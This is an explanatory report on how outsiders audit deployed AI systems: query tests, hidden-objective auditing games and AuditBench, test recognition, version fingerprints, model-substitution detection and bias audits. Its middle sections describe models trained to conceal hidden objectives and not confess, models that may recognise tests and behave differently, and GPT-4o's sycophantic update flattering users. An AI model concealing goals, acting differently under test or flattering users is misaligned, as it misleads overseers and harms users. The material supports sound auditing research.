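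The language model found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, and a conventional script found it in all 24 of its runs. Liu and Yang wrote the script to search for the three kinds of flaw they had planted and gave it a list of established risk factors, so it was in much the same position as an auditor who starts from a stated rule. The language model had to report problems in the same three forms, but it received neither the list nor a search procedure. Of its 1,089 checkable reports, 60% failed a check that the researchers had fixed in advance. Most of those described real but small irregularities, but 15% of all the checkable reports described something that the researchers couldn't find in the audited model.

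Liu and Yang also gave the auditor the weights of two models. Its description of them accounted for 95.1% of the variation in their predictions, compared with 94.7% with queries alone. Neither model contained a planted flaw, so the comparison doesn't show whether weights help to find one. The conditions also favoured queries, because the auditor received exact risk scores, which reveal far more than "approve" or "refuse", and the flaws were large. One kind affected 6% to 13% of patients and would turn a predicted risk of 50% into 27%.

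### Searching for a hidden objective

An auditor may also have to look for a fault that nobody has described. In 2025, Samuel Marks of Anthropic and colleagues tested this in an auditing game, reported in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. According to *Diff Mining* (2026), they gave a language model 52 false beliefs about reward models, the software that scores a model's outputs during training. One was that reward models prefer recipes containing chocolate, even where chocolate is plainly wrong. They then trained the model to conceal these beliefs, and teams of researchers tried to identify its hidden objective.

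Three of the four teams uncovered the objective. According to Goyal and colleagues, a team with the weights and the training data succeeded, and the team limited to queries did not. This supports Casper and colleagues, but only one team worked under the restriction, and it lacked both the weights and the training data. The result therefore can't show which of the two it needed, or whether another team would have succeeded without either.

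A larger experiment, by contrast, found that the most effective tool needed no access to the model's internals. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model and submitted ten guesses. It identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat and 58.0% with the best tool. With that tool, a second language model wrote many varied openings for a piece of text, and the target model continued them outside its usual role as an assistant. Tools that read or altered the target's activations helped a little on some models and not on others, and one of them reduced the success rate to 22.3%.

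The agent often had useful evidence but failed to use it, so these figures reflect its skill as well as its access. It never received the training data, which the successful team in the game had. The best tools helped mostly with models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. On models trained with example conversations, the gains were modest and largely disappeared after the tougher of two kinds of training not to confess. "Black-box" access here also includes more than a customer usually gets, because the best tools require the provider to accept text without the chat format or to let the auditor write the start of the model's reply.

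### When the model recognises the test

Language models can often tell a test from ordinary use. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work in which frontier models distinguished transcripts of the two well above chance, and *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar distinction in the activations of six open models. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), which describes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, warns that if a model acts on this ability, its test results could fail to predict its behaviour in use.

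A rule that holds only under test conditions may therefore fail with customers, even if the provider is honest and has altered nothing. Hiding the audit set from the provider doesn't solve this, because the model still processes every input and may still recognise a test. The lender's auditor should make her test applications look like ordinary ones and send the two halves of each pair separately, through the channel that customers use. Test recognition mainly weakens a clean result. If the assistant treats two names differently, it has still broken the rule, even if the applications were obviously a test.

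### What queries alone can settle

An outsider can find breaches of invariance, monotonicity and probability rules with queries alone. She can also find breaches of a limit on the gap between groups if she can make several thousand queries. In both cases, a provider that wants to help without giving access to its model's internals can supply raw scores instead of only decisions, since changing the name in a query may change the score even when the decision stays the same.

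Queries are much worse at finding a breach with a rare trigger. If the assistant approved any application containing a particular phrase, the auditor would have to guess the phrase, and she would do better with the training data or a search guided by the weights. Queries can show that the assistant doesn't follow an announced policy, such as refusing everyone whose debts exceed 40% of income, but decisions that match the policy can't show that the policy produced them. Queries also can't establish that the assistant's stated reasons are its real ones, because that depends on how it reached the answer. All these checks assume that the system customers use produced each answer from the input the auditor sent.

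## Measurements of whether the system tested is the system served

An auditor who finds breaches in the lending assistant also needs to know which configuration she tested, and she can't tell that from the endpoint's name. Suppose she reports 12 breaches in March, and the lender resubmits her pairs in June and finds none. Her finding may have been wrong, the lender may have run the test differently, or the assistant may have changed. If nobody can tell whether the assistant changed, the June result doesn't refute the March one, and the March result gives a regulator little reason to think today's applicants face the same treatment.

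### A model that changed under its own name

OpenAI's ChatGPT went through such a change in April 2025, when it had 500 million weekly users, according to the company's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The fullest account is its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI released a new version of its GPT-4o model over Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them towards impulsive actions. Late on Sunday, OpenAI tried to reduce the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

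Anyone who tested GPT-4o in ChatGPT during those six days could have reached the old version, the new one, or the new one with altered instructions, all under the same name. A rule against flattery might require the model to judge a business plan equally good whether or not the user claims to have written it. GPT-4o might have passed a test of this rule on the Wednesday before the release, failed it on Saturday and passed again the following Wednesday.

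OpenAI hadn't announced the update because it expected the effect to be subtle. It had already released five major updates under the GPT-4o name in less than a year. It also tests new versions on a few users before release, so two people can get different models on the same day. None of its checks stopped the update. The automated evaluations looked good and the trial users liked the new version. A few expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. It has since promised to announce even subtle updates.

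*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) discusses reports from late December 2025 that xAI's model Grok could generate sexualised images of minors. The European Commission opened proceedings, and a group of American state attorneys general demanded action. According to the paper, it remains unclear which version of Grok produced the images and which one xAI deployed to fix the problem.

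### Stable references

Ristea and Mavroudis call a reference stable if a name leads to the same configuration every time anyone uses it within a stated context, such as a period, country or group of users. The reference fails if the name leads to two materially different configurations. A claim that relies on an unstable name is "unbound". It may be true of the system the auditor tested, but later readers can't find out which system that was.

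Git, a tool for tracking versions of code, gives each saved version an identifier computed from its contents, so changing the code changes the identifier. Developers can also refer to a version by a tag, such as "release 2", which stays in place only because they agree not to move it, or by a branch, which is meant to move to the newest version whenever someone adds code. The name of a hosted AI model looks like a tag, but the provider often changes which version it refers to, as happens with a branch.

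How much stability an auditor needs depends on how people will use her finding. A researcher who compares two models on one afternoon needs each name to refer to the same configuration for that afternoon. The lender's auditor needs the assistant's name to refer to one configuration in every branch, for as long as anyone relies on her report. A provider can end up serving different configurations under the same name without meaning to deceive anyone, by adjusting a filter, trying a new version on some customers or adapting the service to one country's law.

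### OpenAI's fingerprint field

Developers who use OpenAI's models can request a dated version, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, which is supposed to stay fixed. OpenAI also attaches a short code called system_fingerprint to each reply in its older programming interface. OpenAI says the code identifies the configuration that served the request, and it advised developers to treat a new code as a sign that something had changed.

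Ristea and Mavroudis measured how often the code changed. Between 11 March and 10 May 2026, they sent one prompt to six model names in batches of 100 requests, always from the same account and with the same settings. They collected 11,600 codes for each name, or 69,600 in all.

| Model name, steadiest first | Share of the most common code | Different codes |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 18.8% | 37 |
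| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 14.8% | 77 |
| gpt-4o | 10.4% | 137 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 10.2% | 129 |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 8.4% | 163 |
| gpt-4.1 | 7.2% | 223 |

No model name came close to returning the same code every time. Even for the most consistent name, two replies chosen at random would have had the same code less than one time in five. The codes still contain some information about the model. The undated name gpt-4o shared 121 codes with gpt-4o-2024-08-06, the version it pointed to at the time, while the other two dated versions of GPT-4o shared none with any other name.

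A changed code shows that OpenAI labelled two replies differently, but not that the weights changed or that the model would answer differently. OpenAI hasn't published exactly what the code covers, so a new one could reflect a different model, an update to the serving software or another type of chip. Ristea and Mavroudis recorded the codes without comparing the model's behaviour, so they can't say how often the two changed together. Their finding that auditors can't use the code as a stable reference is well supported. They also say this finding undermines the assumption that dated names lead to a consistent configuration. By their own definition, that would matter only if the configurations differed materially, which they didn't test.

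An unchanged code wouldn't prove much either, since the provider sets it. OpenAI's recent documentation marks the code's field as deprecated, and its newer interface omits the field.

The lender's auditor should still guard against configuration changes by sending the applications in random order. If she sends all the applications with one group's names in the morning and the rest in the afternoon, a configuration change at noon could look like an effect of the names. Random order spreads the effects of such changes about equally over both groups.

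### Comparing two samples of text

Since a provider's labels don't identify the system, researchers have tried to identify it from its replies. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) studies open models, whose developers publish the weights for other companies to host. An auditor can run prompts through the published weights herself, send the same prompts to a company's endpoint with the same settings, and test whether the two sets of replies came from the same source.

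The individual replies won't match, because the model chooses its words partly at random. The auditor instead checks whether replies from the two sources resemble each other as much as replies from a single source do. Gao and colleagues measure the similarity S of two replies to the same prompt by counting the positions where they have the same character. They then calculate a distance:

D = S(reference, reference) + S(endpoint, endpoint) − 2 × S(reference, endpoint)

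Each S is an average over many pairs of replies. Suppose, for example, that every reply is "yes" or "no", and that two replies score 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. If the reference model returns "yes" half the time, two of its replies match with probability 0.50. If the endpoint returns "yes" 70% of the time, two of its replies match with probability 0.58, and one reply from each source matches with probability 0.50. D is then 0.50 + 0.58 − 1.00, or 0.08. If both sources returned "yes" equally often, D would average zero.

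In a small sample, chance can push D above zero. To see how far, the auditor can mix the two sets of replies, divide them into two new groups at random and recalculate D, perhaps a thousand times. If fewer than 5% of these random divisions give a distance at least as large as the original, she concludes that the sources differ. An honest endpoint would then fail about one test in 20, and a threshold below 5% would make these false alarms rarer.

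The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real difference. It rises with the number of replies and the size of the difference. If the power is low, a pass is only weak evidence that the model is unchanged. Gao and colleagues measured power using models they had altered, for example by quantising them (storing the weights with fewer digits to save memory) or adding a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern that identifies the text as machine-written). With ten replies to each of 25 prompts, the median power was 77.4%, so the test missed a typical alteration almost a quarter of the time. Power was much lower for the mildest rounding, from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers.

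In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints at nine companies, all offering Meta's Llama models. An endpoint failed only if its replies differed from those of the published weights at both 32-bit and 16-bit precision. Eleven failed: all four of Perplexity's, three of Amazon's, two of Groq's, and one each from Fireworks and Replicate. If all 31 had served the published weights and each had a 1% chance of failing by mistake, fewer than one failure would be expected. Each audit cost at most a dollar. Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. Gao and colleagues disclose this and say they told none of the companies about the work before publishing it.

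A failed test doesn't reveal the cause of the difference, which could be quantisation, a watermark or a software mistake. It also doesn't show that users got worse answers. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the published weights as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. But when endpoints were compared on programming problems, the distance between two endpoints accounted for only 39% of the variation in the difference in their accuracy.

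### Where tests on text fail

Gao and colleagues tested for changes that affect every reply. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, studied providers that answer only some requests with a cheaper model. They simulated an endpoint that used a quantised Llama model for 20% of its replies and the original for the rest. The test flagged this endpoint about 5% of the time, no more often than it would flag one that used only the original. With smaller models, the test detected the substitution less than 20% of the time even when every reply came from the quantised version.

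Other text-only methods also failed to detect quantised models. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers on 10,000 replies from each version, but the classifiers were right only about half the time, no better than chance. In earlier work, the same technique had distinguished unrelated models with about 98% accuracy. A model asked what it is will at most name its family or developer, and a hidden instruction can make it claim to be something else. Quantisation also barely changes scores on standard benchmarks. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a multiple-choice test before quantisation and 77.8% after. A provider that recognises benchmark questions can also send only those to the genuine model.

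The same model can give different outputs on different systems even when the temperature is set to zero. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts at that setting to commercial services and to their own copies of the same models. The outputs never matched exactly, probably because of rounding and differences in software. An auditor who insisted on exact matches would therefore accuse honest providers too.

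They got a stronger signal from the probabilities the model assigned to each word, but many providers reveal few or none of these. Of the methods they examined, they considered hardware attestation the most robust against a determined provider.

### One model, many honest configurations

Honest companies would run the same model differently even on identical hardware and software. They choose how much randomness to allow and whether to exclude unlikely words, discourage repetition or add a default system prompt, and they rarely publish these choices. A strict test will therefore flag many honest companies, but a test loose enough to pass them all may also pass a company that has substituted a different model.

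In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) at the company TokenRhythm Technologies present a test designed to distinguish a substitute model from honest changes in settings. The test is based on the idea that honest settings tend to make a whole batch of replies slightly more or less predictable, while a substitute model writes individual replies that the advertised model would be unlikely to write.

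The auditor sends 200 ordinary prompts and runs each reply through her own copy of the advertised model, which gives the probability of every token. She converts each probability into a surprisal, its logarithm with the sign reversed, which is larger for less likely tokens. Each reply then gets a score:

z = Σ(s − H) / √(Σσ²)

Here s is the surprisal of a token, while H and σ² are the mean and variance of the surprisal of tokens the advertised model would generate at that point. A reply written by the advertised model should score near zero. The auditor next finds the single temperature setting that brings the batch's average score closest to zero, which removes much of the effect of legitimate settings. She then counts the replies that still score above 3.

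To decide how many high scores are too many, she runs the advertised model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations and sets the limit so that no more than 5% of honest batches exceed it under any of them. In the experiments, the limits were between five and eight replies out of 200. If a provider substitutes another model for 10% of requests, about 20 of the 200 replies come from the substitute, and six to nine high scores are enough to flag the endpoint.

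Mei and colleagues tried the test on 26 apparently honest endpoints serving two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it. They also collected replies from six substitute models, for a total of 143,955 responses. The highest false alarm rate among the 26 endpoints was 6.9%, and only four had a rate above 0.4%. The table gives the share of audits that detected 10% substitution with 200 requests, with replies capped at 30 or 400 tokens.

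| Advertised model | Substitute | Short replies | Long replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another developer | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside host | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer's platform | 42% | 0% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Gemma-4-26B-A4B, a cheaper relative | 89% | 100% |

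Across all 16 combinations of substitute and reply length, the detection rate was at least 69% in 13, with a median of 99%. The other three all involved the previous release of Qwen. When the old model came from its developer's platform and the replies were long, the test detected it in at most 7% of audits, even with 400 requests, a quarter of which went to the old model. This gap is important because a provider that falls behind on an update, or delays it to save money, will be serving the previous release.

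An audit of 200 requests cost between 0.7 and 15.5 cents in charges and needed two to eight minutes on one graphics chip. The researchers measured the detection rates on mixtures they made by combining real replies from the substitutes with replies from their own copy of the advertised model, so the rates don't show how many companies substitute models.

Mei and colleagues also recalibrated Model Equality Testing, a rival method, to accept the same range of honest settings. It then never detected 10% substitution with 200 requests. They adapted the method themselves and gave it only two replies per prompt, which may have put it at a disadvantage. But it also detected nothing in a separate check with ten replies per prompt, which is closer to its original design.

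API-TAIL's results depend heavily on which settings the auditor lists as legitimate. An earlier study by the same researchers found that Qwen's developer applies a penalty that discourages repetition. When the researchers left all such penalties off the list, the test flagged the developer's own endpoint in 26.9% of audits with short replies. It also flagged one host, which openly adds its own system prompt, in 79% of audits with short replies and 99% with long ones. A lending assistant would almost certainly have special instructions, so the auditor would need a copy of them to calculate the right probabilities.

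Even a fairly low false alarm rate can produce many mistaken accusations when few providers cheat. Suppose 5% of endpoints substitute another model, and the test catches 69% of them. If it also flags 6.9% of honest endpoints, about two-thirds of the endpoints it flags are honest. If it flags only 0.4% of honest endpoints, about a tenth of those flagged are honest. A flag is a good reason to repeat the test and question the provider, but weak grounds for a penalty.

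### Closed models

These comparisons require a copy of the advertised model. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the weights of their main models, so outsiders can't produce reference replies or calculate the probabilities that API-TAIL needs.

An outsider can still compare a closed model with itself because, as Gao and colleagues point out, the reference sample can come from the same endpoint at an earlier date. The lender's auditor could save several hundred replies to ordinary prompts on the day of her test and collect new ones later. A clear difference would be evidence that the assistant had changed. She could use the same method to compare the endpoint she tested with the one the branches use. The method can't show that either endpoint runs the model the lender advertises.

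Ristea and Mavroudis suggest splitting the prompts for such comparisons into public and private sets, and replacing the private ones over time. Anyone can repeat the public comparison, but the provider can learn those prompts and keep its replies to them unchanged. If only the replies to the private prompts change, the provider may have adapted to the test. The method must also tolerate the routine configuration changes described above, or it will raise constant alarms. Ristea and Mavroudis concede that such a comparison cannot prove that the system tested is the system served if the provider can recognise the test prompts.

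For a consistency rule, running the test again with fresh pairs is often simpler. This shows whether the current assistant obeys the rule, whatever has changed since the last audit. But if the new test finds no breaches, the lender can't conclude that the earlier finding was mistaken.

### Retired models

Once a provider has withdrawn a model, an auditor may be unable to rerun the original test. One of the forecasters Paleka and colleagues tested was o1-mini, which OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists as shut down since 27 October 2025. The same page gave 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for one of the four dated versions in the fingerprint study, and OpenAI later set 14 January 2027 for the other three. Eight months after Ristea and Mavroudis finished, nobody will be able to repeat their measurements on those versions through the standard service.

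OpenAI announced the January shutdown three months ahead. Its policy commits it to at least six months' notice for generally available models, unless safety or compliance requires less. On OpenAI's forum, one developer complained about the short notice, and another had asked whether anyone still had outputs and logs from an old version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. OpenAI says some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after a shutdown, but they have to ask its sales team.

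*Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (Ku and Siddiqui, 2026) reports 22 model retirements at three providers, with a median of 16.4 months between release and retirement. The sample is small, and a model's retirement date can differ between services. For example, Anthropic withdrew Claude Sonnet 3.7 from its own services in February 2026, while Google Cloud set a later date.

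Under the European Union's AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must keep specified documents for ten years (Article 18) and automatic logs for at least six months (Article 19). Ku and Siddiqui note that neither article requires anyone to keep the model itself available.

Testing a replacement model is no substitute for testing the original. Ku and Siddiqui examined 50 cases in which models had to approve or decline a request. The hosting company Groq had recommended that customers move from Llama 3.3 70B to OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. The two models disagreed on 19 cases, and the approval rate fell from 46% to 12%. Random variation probably explains little of this, since repeated runs of the same model on the same case rarely gave different decisions. However, Ku and Siddiqui chose the comparison after the data existed, and differences in the models' settings may explain part of the gap. The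 result comes from one preprint and one pair of models, and other replacements may differ less.

Which records to keep depends on what a later reviewer needs to establish. If a loan applicant disputes what the assistant decided, a complete log of her application, the reply, the date and the settings may be enough. To show which configuration made the decision, the lender also needs a record of the weights, system prompt and filters, ideally with a commitment to that record published at the time.

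Neither record can show how the assistant would have treated the applicant under another name. The assistant's stated reasons are also a poor guide. In one of Ku and Siddiqui's experiments, the decision stayed the same across three runs while the wording of the reasons changed in 38 of 100 combinations of model and case. A reviewer needs a working copy of the whole configuration to resubmit the application with a different name. With an open model, an auditor can store the weights herself, but she still needs the lender's instructions, filters and settings. With a closed model, the provider would have to keep a copy or deposit one with an independent body. If the provider refuses, the lender can run each real application with a substitute name while the model is still in service, and store both answers.

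## Outside tests of deployed AI systems against consistency rules

Researchers outside the AI companies have tested commercial language models against rules about names, rules about politics and the companies' own published standards of behaviour. They found breaches of all three, but their figures vary widely with the wording of the rule, the prompts and the grader. None of the studies reports that a company changed a model in response to the findings.

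### Names on job and loan applications

Studies that change only a person's name have reached opposite conclusions. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reviews several. In one, models gave the least favourable advice to people with Black women's names. In another, which used more than 750,000 prompts, hiring and salary recommendations favoured names that sounded White and female. Two large studies from 2026 also disagree, and their designs help explain why.

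Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, copied a field experiment in which economists sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to large American employers. They wrote four pairs of candidate profiles for each of about 6,000 real job advertisements. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. Each of 14 models judged 24,024 pairs, seeing one profile at a time and answering "yes" or "no" to a phone interview.

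The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo, answered yes for White names 2.12 percentage points more often than for Black names. The gap among human recruiters in the field experiment was 1.6 points. The 13 newer models either showed no clear gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points for Llama 3.1 8B. Seven of these gaps remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of models tested. A rule of equal treatment forbids a gap in either direction. The researchers call the change in direction a reversal between generations of models, though they tested only one model from the earlier generation.

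GPT-3.5-turbo gave different answers within 1,396 pairs, or 5.8%. It favoured the White name in 953 of them and the Black name in 443. The researchers report no control test with identical pairs, so some of the differing answers may be random, but a gap of 510 is far too large to be chance. Llama 3.1 8B gave different answers within 15% of pairs, with a gap of only three points, and it is unknown how many of those differences the names caused.

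Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found that names had almost no effect on how five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, judged job applications, credit files and emergency medical cases. They put 40 names on 12 profiles in each field and asked the models to rate an applicant from 1 to 5, give a yes-or-no decision, or rank four applicants. They fixed their main test before collecting any data and sent 40,726 requests. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction. In yes-or-no hiring decisions, the gap between Black and White applicants was 0.2 percentage points, and the margin of error excluded a gap of more than about half a percentage point in either direction.

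The two studies don't strictly contradict each other. They share only one model, Qwen3.5-397B. Gao, Jiang and Yan found that it favoured Black names by 1.04 points, but Vohra and Ravikiran's half-point limit applies to the average of five models, which could hide a gap in one of them. The studies also used different profiles, names and instructions.

Vohra and Ravikiran also measured how much the design of the test affected the results. In the ranking task, the applicant listed first gained 0.11 places on average, at least comparable to the largest effect of race or ethnicity they found. They also report nearly concluding that rewording the instructions changed how the models treated Black applicants. The groups in that part of the experiment had received different applications, and the apparent effect all but disappeared once they compared the same applications.

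For the hypothetical lender's auditor, the credit results are reassuring about these five models but not conclusive. Vohra and Ravikiran could rule out an effect on credit ratings as large as one reported in an earlier study of charitable aid, but their ranking test was too imprecise to rule out an effect of that size.

Others could check much of this work. Vohra and Ravikiran released their code, prompts and raw responses, and used profiles that were already public. Gao, Jiang and Yan printed their prompt and took the names from published lists, but their job advertisements came from the database of the company Revelio Labs. Both papers name the models. Neither reports an independent rerun or a reply from a provider.

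A provider could fairly object that the researchers tested general-purpose models with their own instructions, whereas employers buy finished hiring products. According to Gao, Jiang and Yan, a federal judge in California ruled in June 2026 that Workday, which makes such products, must face class-action claims that its screening software discriminated against Black, female and older applicants.

### Anthropic's test of political even-handedness

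In November 2025 Anthropic published a consistency test for political bias, along with its prompts and grading instructions, so that others could run it. Fortune (2025) noted that the Trump administration was then intensifying its campaign against what it called "woke AI".

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test of 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. The two requests in each pair set the same kind of task for opposing political sides, for example defending Democratic and Republican health policies. The rule requires equally helpful responses, with similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. A model would score badly if it wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other. Anthropic's own model Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the responses.

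| Model | Provider | Even-handedness score | System prompt in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 97% | None |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 96% | xAI's |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic | 95% | Anthropic's, from its chat site |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 94% | Anthropic's, from its chat site |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 89% | None |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 66% | Meta's |

Anthropic wrote the rule, picked the topics, supplied the grader and sells two of the models. It had also recently added instructions on even-handedness to the system prompt its own models were given in the test. It acknowledges that such prompts can noticeably affect the scores and that it couldn't configure all the models the same way. Developers who use Claude through the API don't have to follow these standards, so the scores describe Claude as it behaves on Anthropic's chat site.

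Anthropic checked the grader by comparing its verdicts with those of GPT-5, and the two agreed on 92% of pairs. Much of this agreement could be due to chance, because most pairs pass. Two graders that each passed 90% of pairs, roughly the average score in the table, would agree 82% of the time even if their verdicts were unrelated. In a similar exercise with human graders, agreement was only 85%.

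Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 graded a sample of 250 prompts, and that its even-handedness results differed most from Claude's for Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs that Claude failed, in which one response said only that the issue was complex or one side received a clearly more persuasive answer. Llama 4's even-handedness score of 66% therefore depends partly on how strictly the grader applies the rule.

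Phan, Kim and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, have since run the test's public pairs on newer models, in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026). Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 91%, GPT-5.5 90%, DeepSeek V4 Pro 82% and Grok 4.3 53%. Grok 4 had scored 96% in Anthropic's test, but both the model version and the grader had changed, and the system prompt may have changed too, so nobody can tell from the two scores how much of the drop came from a change in Grok.

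The rerun shows that outsiders can use the test without Anthropic's help. It covered different models, so it doesn't confirm Anthropic's original figures. Anthropic later reported 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, again from its own tests. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) also reused the 1,350 pairs, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as grader. It cautions that a grader may favour the style of related models.

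Phan and colleagues also wrote a stricter test, which gives a model the same instruction about two matched subjects and compares the rhetoric of the answers. When they asked GPT-5.5 to criticise Christianity, it listed at least ten kinds of harm. When they asked it to criticise Islam, it declined to make a "blanket attack" and offered a more limited criticism. GPT-5.5 scored 38% on this test and 90% under another rule, though both are meant to detect unequal treatment of political opponents. The best commercial model on the stricter test, Grok 4.1 Fast, scored 47%.

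Their companion measure, Helpfulness Consistency, averages the helpfulness of single answers instead of comparing the two, so a model that helped one side fully and refused the other would score about the same as one that half-helped both. Using both measures, the researchers found that Anthropic's instructions on even-handedness made Claude models' rhetoric more balanced but their answers less helpful, by about the same amount.

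*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) criticises companies' neutrality tests in general for being proprietary and opaque, for considering only the American liberal–conservative divide, and for not asking people what they think of the answers. The criticism about secrecy doesn't fit Anthropic's test well, since the company published the pairs and grading instructions, but the other criticisms are fairer.

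Stray and colleagues call a response neutral if it wins as much approval as possible from both sides of an issue while keeping their approval equal. They had 7,434 Americans rate answers on 20 issues such as abortion and gun control. On average, the standard answers from GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama pleased the liberal side more, while Grok's did not. A model can therefore help both sides equally when they ask for arguments and still answer an open question in a way that one side prefers.

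Even a well-made pair test is hard to apply to factual questions, because the evidence for two opposing claims may not be equally strong. A truthful model asked for research on each side might rightly provide less for one. Stray and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing disputes about values. For example, they asked whether people favour a carbon tax, not whether the climate is changing.

### What the US government asks vendors to show

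Anthropic could decide for itself what counted as even-handed, but a large customer can set its own terms. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. In December the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued a memorandum, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), telling agencies how to apply the order.

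An agency seeking to buy a language model must ask the vendor for an acceptable use policy, a summary document such as a model card, guidance for users, and a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles. The vendor doesn't have to include the results of any political test. An agency may ask for more if it thinks the planned use requires it. OMB's examples include the vendor's own bias evaluations and methods, such as testing pairs of political prompts. They also include system prompts, content filters, and any changes made by a company that resells another developer's model.

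Political bias results belong to the optional part of the OMB memorandum, although the Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts* reported that vendors had to measure and disclose such bias. Hickok (2026) criticises the memorandum for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Agencies need to add the new terms to those contracts only as far as practicable, and at the latest before extending them.

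A purchasing agency can query the product it is buying, so it could run Anthropic's public pairs, or preferably unpublished pairs of its own, on the exact configuration its staff will use. It could ask for the system prompt and rerun the test after each update. OMB doesn't require any of this or specify a particular test or pass mark. It also advises agencies to avoid, where practicable, terms that would force a vendor to hand over sensitive technical data such as model weights.

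Some of the order's requirements can't be checked by testing outputs. For example, developers must not "intentionally encode" partisan judgements unless users ask for them or can readily see them. Querying a system can't establish what its developers intended, so an agency would need training records or internal correspondence to prove a breach.

Unlike academic researchers, the government can impose consequences. OMB tells agencies to make the requirements a condition of payment, so that they can end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a breach. A breach would be hard to prove, because the order forbids manipulating answers "in favor of ideological dogmas" without defining such a dogma. A contract that specified the pairs, the grader and a minimum score would be much easier to enforce. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

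### Testing providers against their own published rules

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec and Anthropic a constitution, which describe how their models should behave. The companies can't easily dismiss these rules because they wrote them. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the models follow such documents.

Ahmed and colleagues took 118 statements from documents by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and used GPT-4.1 to write 20 prompts for each, 2,360 in all. Sixteen models from six developers answered them, and a model acting as judge decided whether each answer complied with the statement. The main result, which they call three-way consistency, uses a document, model and judge from the same company, so a provider can't blame a low score on a rival's judge. A company's model should agree that its own answers follow the company's rules.

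Anthropic's model met this standard in 81.6% of cases, OpenAI's in 75.9% and Google's in 64%. Google's shortfall from full consistency, 36 points, is larger than the gap of nearly 20 points between the best and worst provider that Ahmed and colleagues stress. The scores changed little when they averaged the verdicts of judges from all three companies.

Google has the best grounds for objecting, because its rules came from a 2022 paper on Sparrow, a research chatbot, while the models tested were later Gemini models. Anthropic's rules dated from 2023, and its newest model in the study came out in 2025. An auditor has to match the version of the rules to the version of the model, because otherwise a breach may show only that the company changed its rules.

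Some low scores also came from the wording of the rules. One OpenAI statement tells the model to help prevent imminent harm but to give only generic advice and disclaim expertise. The judges marked several models as non-compliant for explaining how to perform CPR. Although these answers violated the statement as written, they served its purpose, so OpenAI might reasonably decide to correct the rule instead of the model.

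Ahmed and colleagues shared the prompts, the answers and the judges' verdicts, so anyone can regrade the answers without querying the models again. They report no changes by providers in response to the audit.

Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, ran a related test at the company Confidential Core AI. They extracted 1,003 obligations from eleven documents, including OpenAI's Model Spec, Anthropic's constitution and several financial regulations. A panel of three language models kept only those that an assistant could obey or break in a single response. They then wrote four prompts for each remaining obligation, the last of which pressured the model to break it. They left out 88 obligations because testing them would have meant asking for prohibited content.

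GPT-4o failed 70.7% of the binding "hard" constraints in OpenAI's Model Spec. One Claude model failed none of those in Anthropic's constitution, and another failed 9.1%. The Claude percentages may rest on very few constraints, since 9.1% is one in eleven. After adjusting for how hard each document is to follow, Rhodes and Singer found no clear evidence that models follow their own company's document better than other models do.

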